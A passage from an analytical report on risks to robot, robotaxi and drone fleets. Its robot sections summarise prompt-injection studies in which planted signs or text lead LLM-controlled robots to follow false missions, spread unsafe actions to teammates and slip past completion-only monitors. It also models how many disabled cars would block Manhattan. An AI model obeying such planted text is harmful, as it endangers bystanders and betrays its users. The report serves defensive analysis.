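Burbano and colleagues suggested three defences but tested none. Filters could check the image or the model's output for commands. Further training could make models less likely to follow text in a scene. Researchers could also try to adapt methods that give a mathematical guarantee against tampering with part of an image.

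The UC Santa Cruz paper mentions authenticating written instructions as future work. That could suit a household robot that takes orders from four people. It is much harder on a public road, where a car should obey a stranger directing traffic at roadworks. A car that ignored all written text would also miss legitimate instructions. The paper concludes that the robot must decide whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission, which is probably right but mostly restates the problem.

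### How one misled robot can mislead others

Robots that work together exchange positions, sightings and progress reports. Liu and colleagues warn that if a fleet's planning software treats every robot as a trusted sensor, an attacker who controls one robot can use it to influence the others. If a false notice leads one warehouse robot to report a blocked aisle, the others may change course without seeing the notice. Encryption and identity checks don't prevent this, because the report comes from a robot in the fleet. The receiving robots would need independent evidence, such as another robot's view of the aisle.

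*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) measured a similar effect in a simulated kitchen, where GPT-4o-mini controlled teams of two or three robots putting food away. A single request to the model contained what every robot could see, and the reply gave each robot its next action. The researchers added hostile text to one robot's observations to try to make the team break two objects.

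In the two-robot team, the robot with clean observations did some of what the attacker wanted in all five runs. It did so in only three of five when the researchers repeated the test, so the percentages here are rough. In the three-robot team, each clean teammate went wrong in 60 per cent of runs. Text in the first robot's observations affected the robots listed after it in the request, but text in the last robot's observations never affected those listed before it.

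Giving each robot its own request to the model stopped the spread in all five runs. A later variant of the attack partly bypassed this defense through the team's shared memory. False content entered the memory in all five runs, though the clean robot acted on it in only one. The researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so they treat their success rates as an upper limit.

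The misled robot often kept working normally while its teammate did the damage. Someone reviewing only the robots' actions would have blamed the wrong machine. In 13 of 30 team runs with hostile text, the robots finished both their own job and the attacker's, so a monitor that checked only whether they had finished their own job would have reported nothing unusual.

*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that messages forwarded by other robots triggered 61.5 per cent of 832 unsafe events, and that unsafe actions still spread with the newer GPT-5.1.

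### A permitted task for the wrong person

A hijacked robot may do nothing dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a robot ordered to take a package to Room 101. A false notice changes the destination to Room 103, and the robot drives there at a normal speed, hits nobody and delivers the package. It uses only abilities it needed for the original job, but its user never ordered this delivery.

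A check for collisions, excessive force or high speed does not catch unauthorized actions that are physically safe. Chepuri and Srivastava wrote 11 such actions, and a gate that checked only physical safety let all 11 through. They deliberately chose actions that obeyed the safety rules, so the result shows that the gap exists but not how common it is.

The researchers also ran 240 trials in which they injected text to change a robot's mission, and the models followed the false mission in 109. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 18 to 20 per cent of trials, depending on the method of attack, and the open model Qwen2.5 7B in 60 to 83 per cent. Of Claude's 23 failures, 17 involved the wrong object. Neither model switched on a sensor or other capability that the mission had not granted. These preliminary results cover only two models, but they suggest that choosing a better model can greatly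 reduce the risk without removing it. A separate check against a digitally signed mission rejected all 109 actions.

Software agents have the same problem, and thieves have already used prompt injection to steal from crypto agents. An attack on a robot might make it deliver a parcel to the wrong room, photograph a private office or stay still in response to false warnings.

### Comparison with a backend breach

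A backend breach usually affects more machines than prompt injection does. Azdoufal gained access to thousands of machines at once through DJI's servers, whereas a sign affects only the machines that pass it. But prompt injection can also spread widely, depending largely on how the operator has set up the software. If a hundred agents consult the same web page or map service, hostile text there could reach all of them. If a single request to a model produces the plan for a whole warehouse, a notice in front of one robot could affect the rest.

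An attacker could also combine the two routes. Gong and colleagues point out that a compromised cloud service can manipulate the information a robot's model receives, so an intruder in the backend might mislead a fleet without sending it any commands.

Prompt injection is less reliable than backend commands. Viasat's modems carried out the attacker's commands because executing such commands was their normal function, whereas prompt injection works only some of the time, and longer tasks are harder. In the kitchen simulation, Nagaraja and colleagues found that hostile text in a lone robot's observations achieved an average of 63 per cent of a two-step goal but only 15 per cent of a four-step one. An attacker would probably struggle to make many robots perform a complicated sequence, but causing confusion doesn't require every robot to comply. The newest model in any of these experiments is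 about a year old, so the rates for current models could be quite different.

It is less clear which route is easier to detect. A backend intruder may leave unfamiliar logins or an unusual burst of commands in the server's records, while prompt injection may leave neither. In the design that Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha analysed, no component keeps tamper-evident logs, so investigators might be unable to tell whether a hostile sign, a bad plan or an altered command caused an accident.

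A sign used in an attack may alert the public, because someone has to put it where people can see it. But the Santa Cruz signs also worked in Chinese and Spanish, which many passers-by in an English-speaking city couldn't read. The model's written reasoning can also give a warning. In the kitchen, well before one robot did anything wrong, its reasoning mentioned a threat that wasn't in its observations.

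Prompt injection is also harder to fix than the hole in DJI's servers, which the company closed within days. No comparable patch exists for prompt injection. An operator can add checks or change the model across the fleet, but the new model may still occasionally follow text it should ignore.

There is little evidence that prompt injection can scale to a whole fleet. There seems to be no public case of anyone taking over a working robot fleet this way, and only four of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected cover communication between robots. The Santa Cruz results offer some indirect support. Because the same signs worked on new images, vehicles running the same model would probably make the same mistake at the same sign, though each would have to pass it.

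An attack that spread through messages, like a worm, could remove that limit if each misled robot misled more than one other on average. In the three-robot kitchen, hostile text in the first robot's observations misled each of its two teammates in 60 per cent of runs, an average of 1.2 teammates per run. But all three robots took their actions from a single reply by one model, so the experiment did not test whether the two teammates could have misled a fourth robot with its own model.

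## Robotaxis and connected cars

The best-documented harm from fleets of cars is that they stop moving. Large numbers of robotaxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 and in the central Chinese city of Wuhan in March 2026. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, both incidents were malfunctions. There seems to be no public case of an attacker making a fleet of cars crash.

Engineers generally program a driverless car to stop when something goes wrong, because a stopped car is usually less dangerous than a moving one with unreliable computers. Very different faults and attacks can therefore all leave cars stopped in the road.

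### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping in the middle of Wuhan's roads. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Tech Brew reported that cars stopped on expressways without pulling over, some in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides.

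*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the usual figure of at least 100 stopped cars to a traffic officer in a video. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so the known stoppages cover about a tenth of the local fleet. Nobody has explained what happened to the rest. Some were presumably parked or charging at the time, and others may also have stopped, since the officer gave only a minimum.

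*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. A trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service didn't answer his calls, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". The doors would open, but Lu stayed inside because traffic was passing so close. The car pulled off the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded, which suggests that it could still drive and was waiting for something.

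Local media reported waits of up to two hours. Another passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner, and its screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and got out. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats this account from a Chinese newspaper. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

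The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary explanation and said the investigation was continuing. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars' link to the backend was more likely to have failed than their driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud and stopped as a precaution. These accounts are consistent with the message Lu heard, though some may derive from it. As of early September, according to FintecDaily, Baidu had published neither the cause nor the details of its repairs. A lost link is the most plausible explanation, and no official has suggested an attack.

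The outage also affected companies whose cars had kept running. In April, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Three government agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety. Without new permits, companies could not add cars, begin new tests or expand to other cities. Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide said their services were running normally, but their shares fell about 2 per cent that day.

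The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that the ministries did not comment and that Reuters could not immediately verify the suspension. A later article, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), is consistent with a suspension, though it also came from Bloomberg and relied on unnamed sources. It reported in July that some cities were issuing permits again after an industry-wide review ended in late June.

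Baidu's service in Wuhan closed on 1 April and returned in early August, at first only in a few outlying districts, where some users still waited a long time without getting a car. Because of one evening's outage, Baidu lost four months of business in the city where it had its largest fleet, and the whole Chinese industry was held up for about three months. An attacker who wanted to hurt a company might do more damage through the regulators' reaction than through the traffic jam.

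### The San Francisco blackout

The cause of the San Francisco stoppages is much better documented. The blackout of 20 December 2025 began with a fire at a substation, and the stoppages came mainly from the backlog of confirmation requests described earlier. When a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could cross a junction where the traffic lights were out, it waited until somebody answered. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service and had not yet adapted them to its current fleet size.

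In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that lights began failing around noon but that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. According to The Voice of San Francisco, it didn't act sooner partly because it wanted passengers already on board to reach their destinations. The power company's estimates of when the lights would come back had also been too optimistic.

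This kind of queue can get much worse after a small increase in demand. In a hypothetical fleet, remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute. If 55 arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 70 arrive, the queue grows by ten cars a minute and reaches about 300 after half an hour. A fleet could therefore handle a blackout well all afternoon and then jam within an hour.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of a stop the car could not end without outside help. That averages just under two stops per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) used a similar figure, but both seem to have mistaken stops for cars.

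Waymo points out that some of these stops had nothing to do with dark traffic lights, since a car stuck behind someone else's vehicle could also be counted. But the total doesn't include how long the stops lasted, which matters more to the people behind them. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the car. A Waymo spokesperson put the number of these cases at 62, and SFCTA put it at 63 or more. Emergency workers moved two of the cars.

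The most serious consequences came from a few cars. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city's dispatch centre called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars, the same overload that had stopped them, had also slowed the hotline.

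Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do. Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. These changes should help in another power cut, but may do little if hundreds of cars run into a different problem at once. Koopman argued in Aaj News' *Waymo’s outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake.

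### What the malfunctions reveal about an attack

A car stopped in the fast lane blocks traffic whether a server failed or an intruder sent the order, so the two incidents are good evidence of what an attack could do. About 100 stopped cars were enough to strand passengers for up to two hours and overwhelm a large company's customer service, and three cars in the wrong places obstructed an ambulance and two fire crews.

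The San Francisco and Wuhan incidents are poor evidence about whether an attacker could stop a fleet. The trigger in San Francisco was a power cut across a large part of the city, which an outsider couldn't reproduce by breaking into Waymo. The cause in Wuhan is unpublished. If a broken link did stop the cars, anyone able to break it could presumably stop them too, but nobody outside Baidu can say how hard that would be.

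An attack could be worse than either malfunction. Waymo kept control of its fleet throughout the blackout, so it could respond to the waiting cars and clear the rest off the streets. An intruder in the backend might interfere with both, and the company might have to shut down its servers to get the intruder out. After the attack on Viasat's satellite network, repairs took weeks, partly because many of the modems could no longer receive fixes remotely. An attacker could also wait for rush hour, whereas the Wuhan outage began at around nine in the evening, when roads are usually quieter.

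Some of the trouble in San Francisco would have happened without any robotaxis. Dark traffic lights had already snarled the streets, and police officers were directing traffic by hand. No study appears to have measured how much of the delay Waymo's cars caused. The next outage may also go differently. For example, a draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would require a car to use its own onboard systems to handle a loss of contact.

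### False orders in Moscow

In September 2022, attackers used a taxi fleet to block traffic in Moscow without tampering with the cars. They sent drivers for Yandex Taxi, a Russian ride-hailing service, dozens of fake orders to the same place, causing a huge traffic jam. Yandex confirmed that attackers had tried to disrupt its service, according to Euronews (2022). Forbes reported that the jam lasted more than two hours. Yandex planned to compensate drivers who had been stuck for at least 40 minutes.

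The hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility on Twitter. Such claims are easy to make, and Yandex didn't name anyone in the statement quoted by Euronews.

These cars had human drivers, who could see the jam forming and had good reason to avoid it, yet many still got stuck. A robotaxi would probably be no harder to mislead. A false order comes from the company's real backend and is for an ordinary trip that the car can make safely, so identity checks, collision checks and encryption wouldn't stop it.

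A company can best detect such an attack in its ordering system, where it can see that an unusual number of cars are going to one spot. Yandex said it had improved its algorithm for detecting and preventing these attacks. But many people also order cars from one place when a concert ends, so a strict rule would sometimes refuse real customers.

Whether this was a hijacking is debatable. The attackers made part of the fleet act for them, but they used a function open to any customer and never took control of anything. Unlike a break-in, the method affects only the cars that accept the orders, and it can't keep them at the destination once the company cancels the orders. But dozens of orders were enough, fewer than the number of cars that stopped in Wuhan, because all the cars went to the same place.

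### How many stopped cars can block a city

Skanda Vivek and three other physicists tried to calculate what would happen if an attacker disabled many cars at once (Vivek, Yanni et al., 2019, *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*). They left aside how the attacker gets in and noted that many of the scenarios security experts worry about end with the hacked cars stopping and becoming obstacles for everyone else.

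The researchers first simulated a three-lane road that looped back on itself, so the number of cars stayed constant. Each simulated driver kept a safe distance from the car ahead and changed lanes when that helped traffic move. After 100 seconds, the researchers stopped randomly chosen cars where they were. They repeated this at traffic levels from an almost empty road to bumper-to-bumper, and disabled anywhere from none to all of the cars.

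In about 85 per cent of the simulations, traffic stopped completely. In the other 15 per cent it kept moving, but much more slowly. These percentages depend on which cases the researchers chose to simulate, and in many of those a large part of the traffic was disabled. The 85 per cent figure is therefore not the chance that a real attack would close a road.

Traffic on the simulated road stopped because the disabled cars formed a barrier, with one in every lane, too close together for another car to weave between them. Physicists call this percolation, which is when scattered pieces join up by chance into something that reaches all the way across, as the gaps between coffee grounds do when they let water through. Such a barrier closes the road at once, even when there is hardly any other traffic, whereas an ordinary jam behind a breakdown builds up gradually as more drivers arrive.

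On a two-lane road, the mathematics is fairly simple. Vivek and colleagues assume that two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes block the road if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, which is twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. If the two cars are at random positions on a road of length *L*, the chance that they are within a distance *s* of each other is

*q* = (*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*).

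With *n* disabled cars in each lane there are *n*² possible pairs, and the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n*²).

On one kilometre of road, *q* is about 2.8 per cent. Six disabled cars in each lane make 36 pairs, so *P* is about 64 per cent, close to the roughly 60 per cent that Vivek and colleagues report for the same density. Six cars per kilometre per lane is less than 5 per cent of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic. The risk rises steeply because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of disabled cars in each lane. One disabled car is enough to block a single-lane road, but extra lanes make a road harder to block because a disabled car in each lane has to line up with the others.

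The formula treats the pairs as independent, which isn't strictly true because each car belongs to several pairs. It still matched the simulations very closely, and it also held for recorded positions of real cars on American roads.

They then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. For a given density of disabled cars, they calculated each road's chance of closing, closed roads at random according to those chances, and measured how much of the remaining network was still connected. Up to about ten disabled cars per kilometre per lane, only small pieces broke off, and nearly every hospital and fire station could still be reached from the rest of the island. At about 13, the network broke up, and the second largest piece was comparable in size to the largest. Above about 20, almost every road was blocked.

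Today's robotaxi fleets are much too small to do this. Thirteen disabled cars per kilometre per lane is about a tenth of the cars that could fit on Manhattan's roads, or some 30 per cent of those present in moderate traffic. With fewer than about 2,500 disabled cars, more than 95 per cent of the street network stayed open. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars, and Apollo Go had slightly more than that in Wuhan. KQED put Waymo's whole fleet at about 3,000 cars in March 2026. It has grown since, but it is spread over several cities. The thresholds are for Manhattan and would be different elsewhere, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale.

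The study is more worrying for ordinary internet-connected cars, which were its subject. The four largest manufacturers each made around 10 per cent of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated that disabling one manufacturer's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40 per cent chance of breaking up Manhattan's road network, and disabling two manufacturers' cars would almost certainly break it up.

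That estimate assumes that all of a manufacturer's cars are connected and that the attacker could stop every one of them. Neither was true in 2019. Vivek (2021), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, estimated that only 20 per cent of American vehicles could connect to the internet. But the share was growing every year, so the first assumption is probably more realistic now. The second remains unproven. Researchers demonstrated the 2015 Jeep flaw on only one vehicle, although it led to a recall of 1.4 million.

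Vivek and colleagues also tested a defence. If the connected cars in a city used 20 separate networks, each with 5 per cent of the cars, a breach of any one network would have less than a 10 per cent chance of splitting the street network into disconnected parts. This result supports dividing a fleet into cells, but only if the networks are independent. Twenty networks that rely on the same supplier's software could all fail together.

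The assumption that disabled cars end up at random positions is doubtful for robotaxis, which gather where customers are. In San Francisco, many stopped at dark junctions because they needed confirmation there. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street might mean moving particular cars first. The Manhattan model also ignores blockages inside junctions. The researchers estimated that this affects only about one junction on the island, but that estimate also assumes random placement.

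Clustering could make the damage smaller or larger. Ten cars stuck in one queue may block a single road, while the same ten spread out might block several. But a cluster can also close one area with far fewer cars than the model requires, as the fake orders did in Moscow. Vivek later found that the position of a blockage matters as well as the number of cars, because many drivers' routes pass through the same few junctions. In one simulation, 2,500 disabled cars blocked more than 70 per cent of the roads in a single neighbourhood, even though they were placed at random. The figure of 13 is therefore a threshold for city-wide collapse, and serious local disruption can begin well below it.

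The Manhattan calculation does not model time either. It assumes that disabled cars never move again and that no queues form behind them. Treating the cars as permanently stuck makes the results too pessimistic for an event like the blackout, when most of the cars drove on by themselves. Leaving out queues makes the results too optimistic, and the researchers' additional simulations found that traffic slowed at densities below the threshold.

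### Deliberate collisions

Researchers have shown that an attacker can control almost all of a single car's important functions. Vivek cites demonstrations in which hackers gained control of brakes, engine and steering, and the Jeep research is the best-known example. A skilled team with enough time could therefore probably make some models of car crash.

Nobody has publicly shown the same thing on a fleet. An attacker would need several more things, including a channel that can move the cars as well as stop them. Remote assistance could provide that channel at companies such as Baidu, whose remote operators can drive the cars. But a person can presumably drive only one car at a time, so a stolen operator's account would endanger a few cars rather than hundreds.

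An attacker who wanted hundreds of cars to crash would have to change the driving software. The update channel could in principle carry such a change. Waymo's update after the blackout, for instance, changed how all its cars behave at dark traffic lights. But there is no published evidence that an outsider has ever got malicious driving software through a robotaxi company's signing, testing and release process. That is only mildly reassuring, because outside researchers can't buy a Waymo and take it apart as they can a robot vacuum.

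Stopping a fleet is also easier than making it crash. The failure of a single shared part can stop the fleet, while a coordinated crash requires the attacker's changes to work on every car despite its sensors and collision checks. Many failed attempts to cause a crash would probably end with the car stopping. Vivek and colleagues describe protective software that would stop a car when it detected tampering, which would make collisions less likely but local congestion worse.

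The most likely crashes in a mass stoppage are the kind that happened in Wuhan, where other drivers ran into cars that had stopped in front of them. Nobody was hurt, but about 100 stops in one evening is a small sample, and we can't infer much from it about what would happen if 1,000 cars stopped on fast roads in heavy traffic or rain.

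## Drones, delivery robots and warehouses

A hijacked delivery machine can hit people or fail to deliver what they need. Most are light, slow or fenced in, which limits the damage from a collision, though driverless trucks are an exception. These features don't limit the harm from missed deliveries, and several recent cyberattacks give some idea of how serious that harm can be.

### What the machines can hit, and who can stop them

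Amazon's drone service, Prime Air, was making thousands of deliveries a day from 11 American sites in August 2026, according to *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026), an article on the company's website. Amazon planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, about six times as many as in August. The drones carry items of up to 5 pounds (2.3 kg), including groceries and medicines. Each site covers about 175 square miles, a circle with a radius of roughly 7.5 miles, so a hijacked drone would probably stay within one metropolitan area.

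The parcel limit understates the danger, because the aircraft is much heavier than the parcel. Amazon's current model weighs about 80 pounds (36 kg) with its load. The damage in a collision depends largely on kinetic energy, ½*mv*², where *m* is mass and *v* is speed. The table uses round figures for three kinds of machine.

| Machine | Loaded mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sidewalk robot | 36 kg | 6 km/h | 50 joules |
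| Delivery drone | 36 kg | 100 km/h | 14,000 joules |
| Long-haul truck | 36,000 kg | 100 km/h | 14,000,000 joules |

Sidewalk robots are the least dangerous of these. Starship Technologies, one of the largest operators, had more than 2,700 in October 2025, mostly moving at walking pace. Some competitors' robots are heavier and faster, but a passer-by can usually step around one, and two adults can carry a small one away. The people most at risk are probably those who can't step aside, such as a wheelchair user when a stopped robot blocks the only ramp.

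People on the ground can do little about a drone overhead. Amazon's drones monitor the airspace and avoid obstacles on their own, so a false destination wouldn't necessarily cause a crash, but faulty software could. In December 2024, two of the company's drones crashed within minutes of each other at a test site in Oregon. Bloomberg later reported that a software update had made a sensor less reliable in rain, and that the drones cut their motors in mid-air because the software wrongly registered that they had landed. This was an accident, but it shows that one update can bring down several aircraft in the same way.

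Driverless trucks are still rare. By June 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles, and the freight carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 vehicles with Aurora's system, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). The fleet could grow quickly. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, wants to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. Aurora's competitor Kodiak had only about 35 trucks in 2025 and used them mainly off public highways, to haul sand. In September 2026 it still expected to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

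Paxton points out that a truck needs much more distance to stop than a car, and a disabled truck may block several lanes or hide the road ahead from other drivers. A human driver would put out flares, but a driverless truck has nobody to do this, so Aurora has had to work on warning lights as a substitute. Nobody can steer an Aurora truck remotely, so staff presumably can't drive a stranded one off the road from their desks.

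Some self-driving trucks still carry a person. Soon after Aurora's first driverless runs in May 2025, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put observers back in the cabs. Paccar's chief executive said in July 2026 that the company did not plan to take drivers out yet, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. Somebody in the cab could probably stop a hijacked truck if the brake pedal works independently of the driving software, but much of the commercial case for driverless trucks depends on removing that person.

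Warehouse robots make up the largest fleets. In July 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, with the fleet spread over more than 300 sites, and introduced an AI model that coordinates the robots' routes. The robots now share a dependence on that model, but fences keep most of them away from people, and staff on site can halt them. The public would mainly notice an attack through a fire or late orders. In July 2021, three robots collided in a London warehouse belonging to the online grocer Ocado, starting a fire that closed the site for several days and led Ocado to cancel orders.

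### Diverting one drone and commanding a fleet

In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone. Iranian officials said their forces had brought it down electronically. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had cut the drone's communications and used false satellite navigation signals to make it land there. American officials confirmed the loss but blamed a malfunction.

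The engineer's account is doubtful. Military receivers can use encrypted navigation signals, which are much harder to imitate than civilian ones. Such an aircraft would normally also track its position with internal motion sensors. No independent investigator has publicly examined the drone or its flight records. Iran clearly had the aircraft, but how it came down remains unknown.

Six months later, a University of Texas at Austin team led by Todd Humphreys used false navigation signals to interfere with a civilian drone's flight. The US Department of Homeland Security observed the test at a military range in New Mexico. From several hundred metres away, the team made a small hovering helicopter drone drop towards the ground, and a safety pilot took over before it crashed. The test did not show that an outsider could send a drone on a whole new mission, and the drone relied on civilian signals,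 so the result lends little support to the Iranian claim.

Other researchers have since found weaknesses in commercial drones' radio links and software. In 2016 Nils Rodday showed he could take over a professional drone that cost tens of thousands of dollars and was used by police forces. In 2023 a team from Ruhr University Bochum and the German research centre CISPA reported 16 flaws in DJI's drones, some of which could crash a drone in flight. DJI fixed them before the team published. Gong and colleagues point out that robots controlled by large AI models inherit the older threats, including false sensor signals and insecure communications, and add new ones.

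All of this work concerned one aircraft at a time. A false navigation signal affects only receivers within range of the transmitter. A powerful transmitter can mislead many aircraft in a region, as airline pilots near war zones have found, but interference in Texas would not affect Amazon's drones in Michigan. A false signal also gives the attacker crude control at best. By contrast, an intruder in an operator's backend might be able to send valid orders to every site without being near any of the drones.

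There is much less research on that kind of access. In 2018 the security company Check Point revealed a flaw in the way DJI identified its customers online. An attacker could have used it to see customers' flight records and photographs, as well as live camera views and positions for drones that businesses managed through DJI's online service. Check Point did not report that an attacker could fly the drones. DJI fixed the flaw and said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

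The public record described here contains no malicious takeover of a fleet of delivery drones, sidewalk robots, driverless trucks or warehouse robots. Companies have little reason to publicise an attack, so small ones may have gone unreported. The Physical AI Report's *New White Paper Examines the Growing Risk of Deliberate Misuse* (2026), a press release about the misuse of delivery robots, drones and driverless cars, says the subject gets too little attention. Yet in the only incident it describes, one person disrupted a robotaxi company's service by organising fifty people to use its public app.

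### What missed deliveries cost

The closest recent parallel is an attack on supermarket fridges in France. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took remote control of refrigeration equipment across the country and used it to warm the food inside. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said they had targeted 700 sites, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). The attack used ordinary commercial machines to cause physical damage in many places at once, although the fridges were not robots or AI agents and belonged to several competing chains.

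Early figures are uncertain. Ynet's *Hackers heat French supermarket fridges to 50°C* (2026) reported that the attackers had targeted at least 300 Intermarché and Netto stores, while the group that owns Intermarché confirmed direct effects at about 150 of its stores. Ynet also reported that equipment reached 50°C for six hours, but Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026) describes 50°C as the temperature the hackers set, so some units may never have become that hot. There is less doubt that the attack ruined food, since some stores threw away their entire stock of perishables. The attack also started fires.

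Xinhua cites a French news channel's estimate that the attack cost several million euros. If the total was €5 million, the 700 sites lost an average of about €7,000 each. That would hurt a small shop but would not threaten a country's food supply, because undamaged stores could keep selling and the others could restock.

The same attack on medicines could be worse. Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told the Senate that laboratories and pharmacies that store vaccines have similar equipment, according to 24matins' *Frigos piratés en supermarché* (2026). He blamed the supermarket hacks on basic lapses such as weak passwords, not the sophisticated flaws some analysts had suspected. ANSSI worked with the health sector to check that the sector's fridges were secure, but the agency cannot make supermarkets follow its advice.

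Other attacks have stopped deliveries without damaging any goods. In the same week as the French attack, a cyber incident at the grocery group Ahold Delhaize cut off the websites and apps of five American chains. *Ahold Delhaize cyber incident disrupts grocery orders across the East Coast* (Topping, 2026) reported on 13 October that the incident had disrupted online orders and deliveries but the stores had stayed open. A week later the company had restored many European sites and expected the American ones back within days, according to *Ahold Delhaize Restoring Services Disrupted by Cyberattack* (Arghire, 2026). Most customers could presumably shop in person during the outage, though people who couldn't leave home would have had a harder time.

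A June 2025 attack on United Natural Foods, an American wholesaler and Whole Foods' main supplier, did more damage. Nobody sabotaged the food, but the company took its systems offline, some shops ran short of goods, and recovery took about three weeks. The company estimated that it lost $350–400 million in sales and $50–60 million in profit. Lost sales exaggerate the harm to the public, because many shoppers bought their food elsewhere, but the lost profit alone was probably several times the cost of the French attack.

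The Ahold Delhaize and United Natural Foods outages happened because the companies lost the use of the computers that handle orders. The attackers did not need to control any trucks or robots. Hijackable delivery machines therefore add less to this danger than one might expect, since attackers can already interrupt deliveries by targeting ordinary business systems. Not every attack on a distributor interrupts supplies, however. When hackers stole data from the American medicine distributor McKesson in August 2026, customers had intermittent problems but could still use its systems, according to *Pharmaceutical giant McKesson warns of 'service degradation' following cyberattack* (Greig, 2026).

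The harm from a missed delivery depends largely on how much stock the customer has. If a pharmacy has five days' supply of a medicine, a three-day halt in deliveries does no harm, but an eight-day halt leaves patients without the medicine for three days. Even a short halt could stop production at a factory that receives parts only a few hours before it needs them.

Fast, reliable delivery also encourages customers to keep less in stock. In Rwanda, the American company Zipline flies blood to hospitals by drone. Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues reported in The Lancet Global Health in 2022 that these flights were, on average, at least 79 minutes faster than the estimated time by road. The amount of blood that expired before use fell by about two thirds, presumably because hospitals could keep less in reserve. Smaller reserves reduce waste, but they also leave hospitals with less blood to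 use if the drones stop.

In 2024 a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospital trust involved later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. A late blood delivery could cause similar harm.

Grounding Amazon's drones today would mostly inconvenience people, who could wait for a van or go to a shop. Grounding a blood delivery service could be far more serious, even though its fleet is much smaller. For driverless trucks, collisions are probably still a greater worry than stoppages, because one truck crashing at speed could kill several people. Paxton puts American road freight at more than 30 million tons a day. If Hirschbach's 500 trucks each carried 20 tons a day, stopping them all would remove about 0.03 per cent of that.

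### Hijacked drones and bought ones

An attacker can get many machines at once by hijacking a fleet, but also by buying or building them. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia on trucks. The service said the operation took about 18 months to prepare, so an attack of this size is more realistic for a state than for a lone attacker. But an attacker may not need many drones to cause disruption. In December 2018, London's Gatwick Airport closed for more than a day after reports of drones near the runway, affecting about 140,000 passengers. The police never established who was responsible.

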